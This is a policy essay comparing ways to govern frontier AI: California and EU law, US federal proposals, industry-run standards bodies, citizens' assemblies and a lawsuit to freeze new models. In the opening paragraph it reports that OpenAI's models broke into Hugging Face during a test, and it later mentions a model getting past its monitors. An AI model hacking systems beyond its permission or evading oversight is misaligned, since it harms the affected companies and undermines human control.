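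In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to this break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The eight killings at Tumbler Ridge would have fallen below that threshold.

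The state also has few ways to find out whether companies follow their own frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. But late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects as whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

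Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so it makes sense to let companies design their own precautions, require them to disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better laws. That is reasonable if the evidence reaches the people writing the laws, but after the Hugging Face break-in, the duty to report did not cover the year's most useful evidence.

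New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027. On 18 November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

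### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, but must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

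The European Commission has much stronger powers than California. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model or order it off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

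Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. Ordinary residents can complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. By contrast, EU law gave a photographer three ways to contest the removal of a picture.

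### Proposals in Washington

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would require laboratories to admit outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the act.

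Anthropic shared its own draft bill with "a small number of congressional offices", according to a statement by its head of federal affairs quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The public learned of it in October, when Politico obtained a copy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale in California's law. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

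Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Much of the problem comes from the word "imminent", as it did in OpenAI's rule on contacting the police. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year may pose no imminent risk on the day of its release.

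On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside laboratories, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that laboratories would assess a new model when they began training it or using it internally, and share sensitive findings with evaluators or regulators. The government could block both releases and internal training through a defined administrative process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". None of the principles, as Stanton reports them, gives members of the public a way to object.

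The outline is an essay, not a bill. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, promise to legislate, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. It waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model do research on improving future models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January.

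Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already responded to an earlier essay by asking why the industry should set the pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei's stake in the rules is a good reason for someone else to write them, though it doesn't make them bad rules.

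### A standards body run by the laboratories

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

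李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, gives the fullest account. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the post, the head of METR would be advising the body that accredits auditors.

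The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. In late September, leaders of the frontier companies signed a voluntary White House accord instead. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the accord approves regular meetings between them to set safety standards. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Austin argues that this combination lets the administration tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten the rest.

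The companies model their proposed AI body on FINRA, the industry body that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA also runs an arbitration service through which investors can recover money from brokers, but the published plans for the AI body mention no similar service.

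It is also unclear what would happen to a laboratory that failed a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders.

### Oversight boards and citizens' assemblies

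Yoshino and Lemos would give AI companies a body closer to Meta's Oversight Board. Its members would serve fixed terms, with funding the company couldn't take back. They would make some binding decisions and publish their reasons. They would come from many countries, which matters because people in Lagos may bear the same risk as people in San Francisco but have no vote in California. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of the Board, proposes several such layers of oversight, including "user councils". It also proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no overseer depends on one company, and a mandate to act before harm occurs.

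No laboratory has to adopt these proposals. A board of this kind could review decisions to close accounts, or examine the rule a company uses to decide when to call the police. Nobody outside OpenAI examined its rule before Tumbler Ridge. A board would have more trouble reviewing the release of a model, because it would have no remedy comparable to restoring a deleted post.

A citizens' assembly is meant to represent people who cannot all attend. Organisers select perhaps 100 people by lottery, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear experts and advocates, discuss the subject over several weekends, and make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

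In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a research model on the result. In 2024, Belgium convened an assembly of 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI in Europe. But none of the laws above gives such assemblies any role. A laboratory or government can ignore their advice, just as Amsterdam was free to ignore the council that opposed Smart Check.

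### The lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and cite AI cyberattacks and warnings from the companies' own executives (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

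The case shows how awkwardly courts handle a risk that everybody shares. Under that law, private plaintiffs have to show that the practice has already cost them money or property. A general fear of catastrophe would not be enough, so the four charities suing say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Even so, the judge would first consider the charities' budgets, which have little to do with why they are suing.

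If the case survives, it could offer what none of the other arrangements does. The plaintiffs chose the question themselves, the companies would have to answer it, and a judge could order the companies to hand over documents or halt their work. But judges may well think that elected politicians should decide whether to halt an industry. By 13 November no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

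### Public opinion

Most Americans seem to want more regulation. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while the country puts safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin doesn't give the sample sizes or the full questions. The wording could matter a lot, particularly for the pause, because people may oppose data centres over electricity bills without having a strong view about AI models.

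In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey was done before the incidents of 2026, so these figures may have changed.

The recent polls are better evidence of support for expert checking than for democratic governance, which Austin uses them to argue for. Someone who wants independent safety standards may be happy for engineers to write them. To test support for democratic governance, a pollster would have to ask whether people want a say in the decisions, and whether they would accept slower or less expert decisions in return.

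### The case against wider participation

A detailed account of how a model got past its monitors could also help someone do it again. Suppose that everyone who reads such a file has a 1% chance of leaking it, through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. With six readers, the number of METR staff inside Anthropic, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

With an assembly of 100 people it is

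1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most members of an assembly also couldn't judge what they read. METR's specialists were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk, and lay members with only a few free weekends are unlikely to do better. People who can't assess the evidence tend to follow the most persuasive speaker, so whoever chose the speakers might in effect decide the result.

Participation takes time too. A laboratory might replace a model before an assembly had reported on it. People can die because of the delay if AI would have helped to find a cure sooner, and a country that consults its public could fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

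An open process also doesn't necessarily favour ordinary people. Organisations with paid staff can go to every hearing and read every draft. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Campaign groups are also better organised than the public, and they have their own priorities.

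Finally, people may care more about surviving than about having a voice. Airline passengers want a competent regulator that grounds unsafe aircraft, not a vote on wing design. Suppose a small expert agency could cut the chance of the disaster in the first example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, while a slower, more participatory one could cut it only to 1 in 20,000. The expected deaths would be 800 under the expert agency and 4,000 under the participatory one. It would be hard to justify the extra 3,200 deaths by saying that the public had taken part. Amsterdam's experience gives this view some support. The city dropped Smart Check because it failed its tests, not because the council objected.

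### Replies

Security is a good reason to withhold details, but usually only for a while. Once a laboratory has fixed a weakness or retired the model, describing the weakness is less dangerous. California already requires developers to describe what kind of information they redact and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. A law could add a date on which a regulator decides whether to publish that text. But delayed publication can't help anyone who wants to object before a release, and a method for speeding up AI research might stay dangerous for a long time.

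Cleared representatives could act sooner. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. An assembly could choose five or six of its members or advisers to read a laboratory's full safety case, which would keep the chance of a leak near 6% in the example. A serious drawback is that these delegates would have to ask others to trust conclusions they couldn't explain, much as British special advocates generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent.

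A public summary of the regulator's reasons would reduce that problem. Abiri accepts that organisations can't always explain every decision, and instead suggests stable public principles, short, plain-language explanations of serious decisions, and a predictable way to ask for a second look. A regulator could publish a few pages on each release stating which dangers it examined, what evidence it had to leave out, and what finding would have led it to refuse. Outsiders could then compare those reasons with later events.

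The objection about expertise applies much more to technical questions, such as whether a monitor catches an attack, than to the question of how much danger to accept in return for faster medical research. In a remark quoted by Austin, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI can offer them, but he has no special expertise on that tradeoff. An assembly could set the limit on acceptable danger every year or two, and experts could check each model against it, which would also avoid most of the delay.

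This division of labour depends on measuring the risk fairly well, which nobody can do yet. An assembly's limit of 1 in 10,000 would be of little use if experts couldn't tell whether the real risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. For now, members might do better to decide what evidence a laboratory must produce and what should happen if it can't.

Choosing members by lottery makes lobbying harder, because nobody knows in advance whom to lobby, though interest groups can still press the organisers over the choice of speakers. Expert bodies are also open to outside influence. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI, and a third for the California office that receives the incident reports. They may all be scrupulous, but so few people understand the subject that the same people move between the companies and their overseers.

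Abiri replies to the argument from results by saying that good performance doesn't give anyone the authority to govern. People who never accepted that authority may resist even a system that works well. That is a prediction about what people will believe, and it would not justify the extra deaths in the example. A more convincing reply is that nobody knows which arrangement would be safer. Passengers can trust aviation regulators because of decades of crash statistics, but frontier AI has no such record. The companies that ask the public to rely on experts also choose many of those experts and decide what they may publish.

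If good evidence showed that participation made a catastrophe more likely, it would be right to let experts decide whether to release a model. But that would not justify denying redress to people who suffer identifiable harm. When a model breaks into a company's database, investigators can usually work out whose data it took. A law could require the laboratory to tell those people and pay for the damage without delaying any release.
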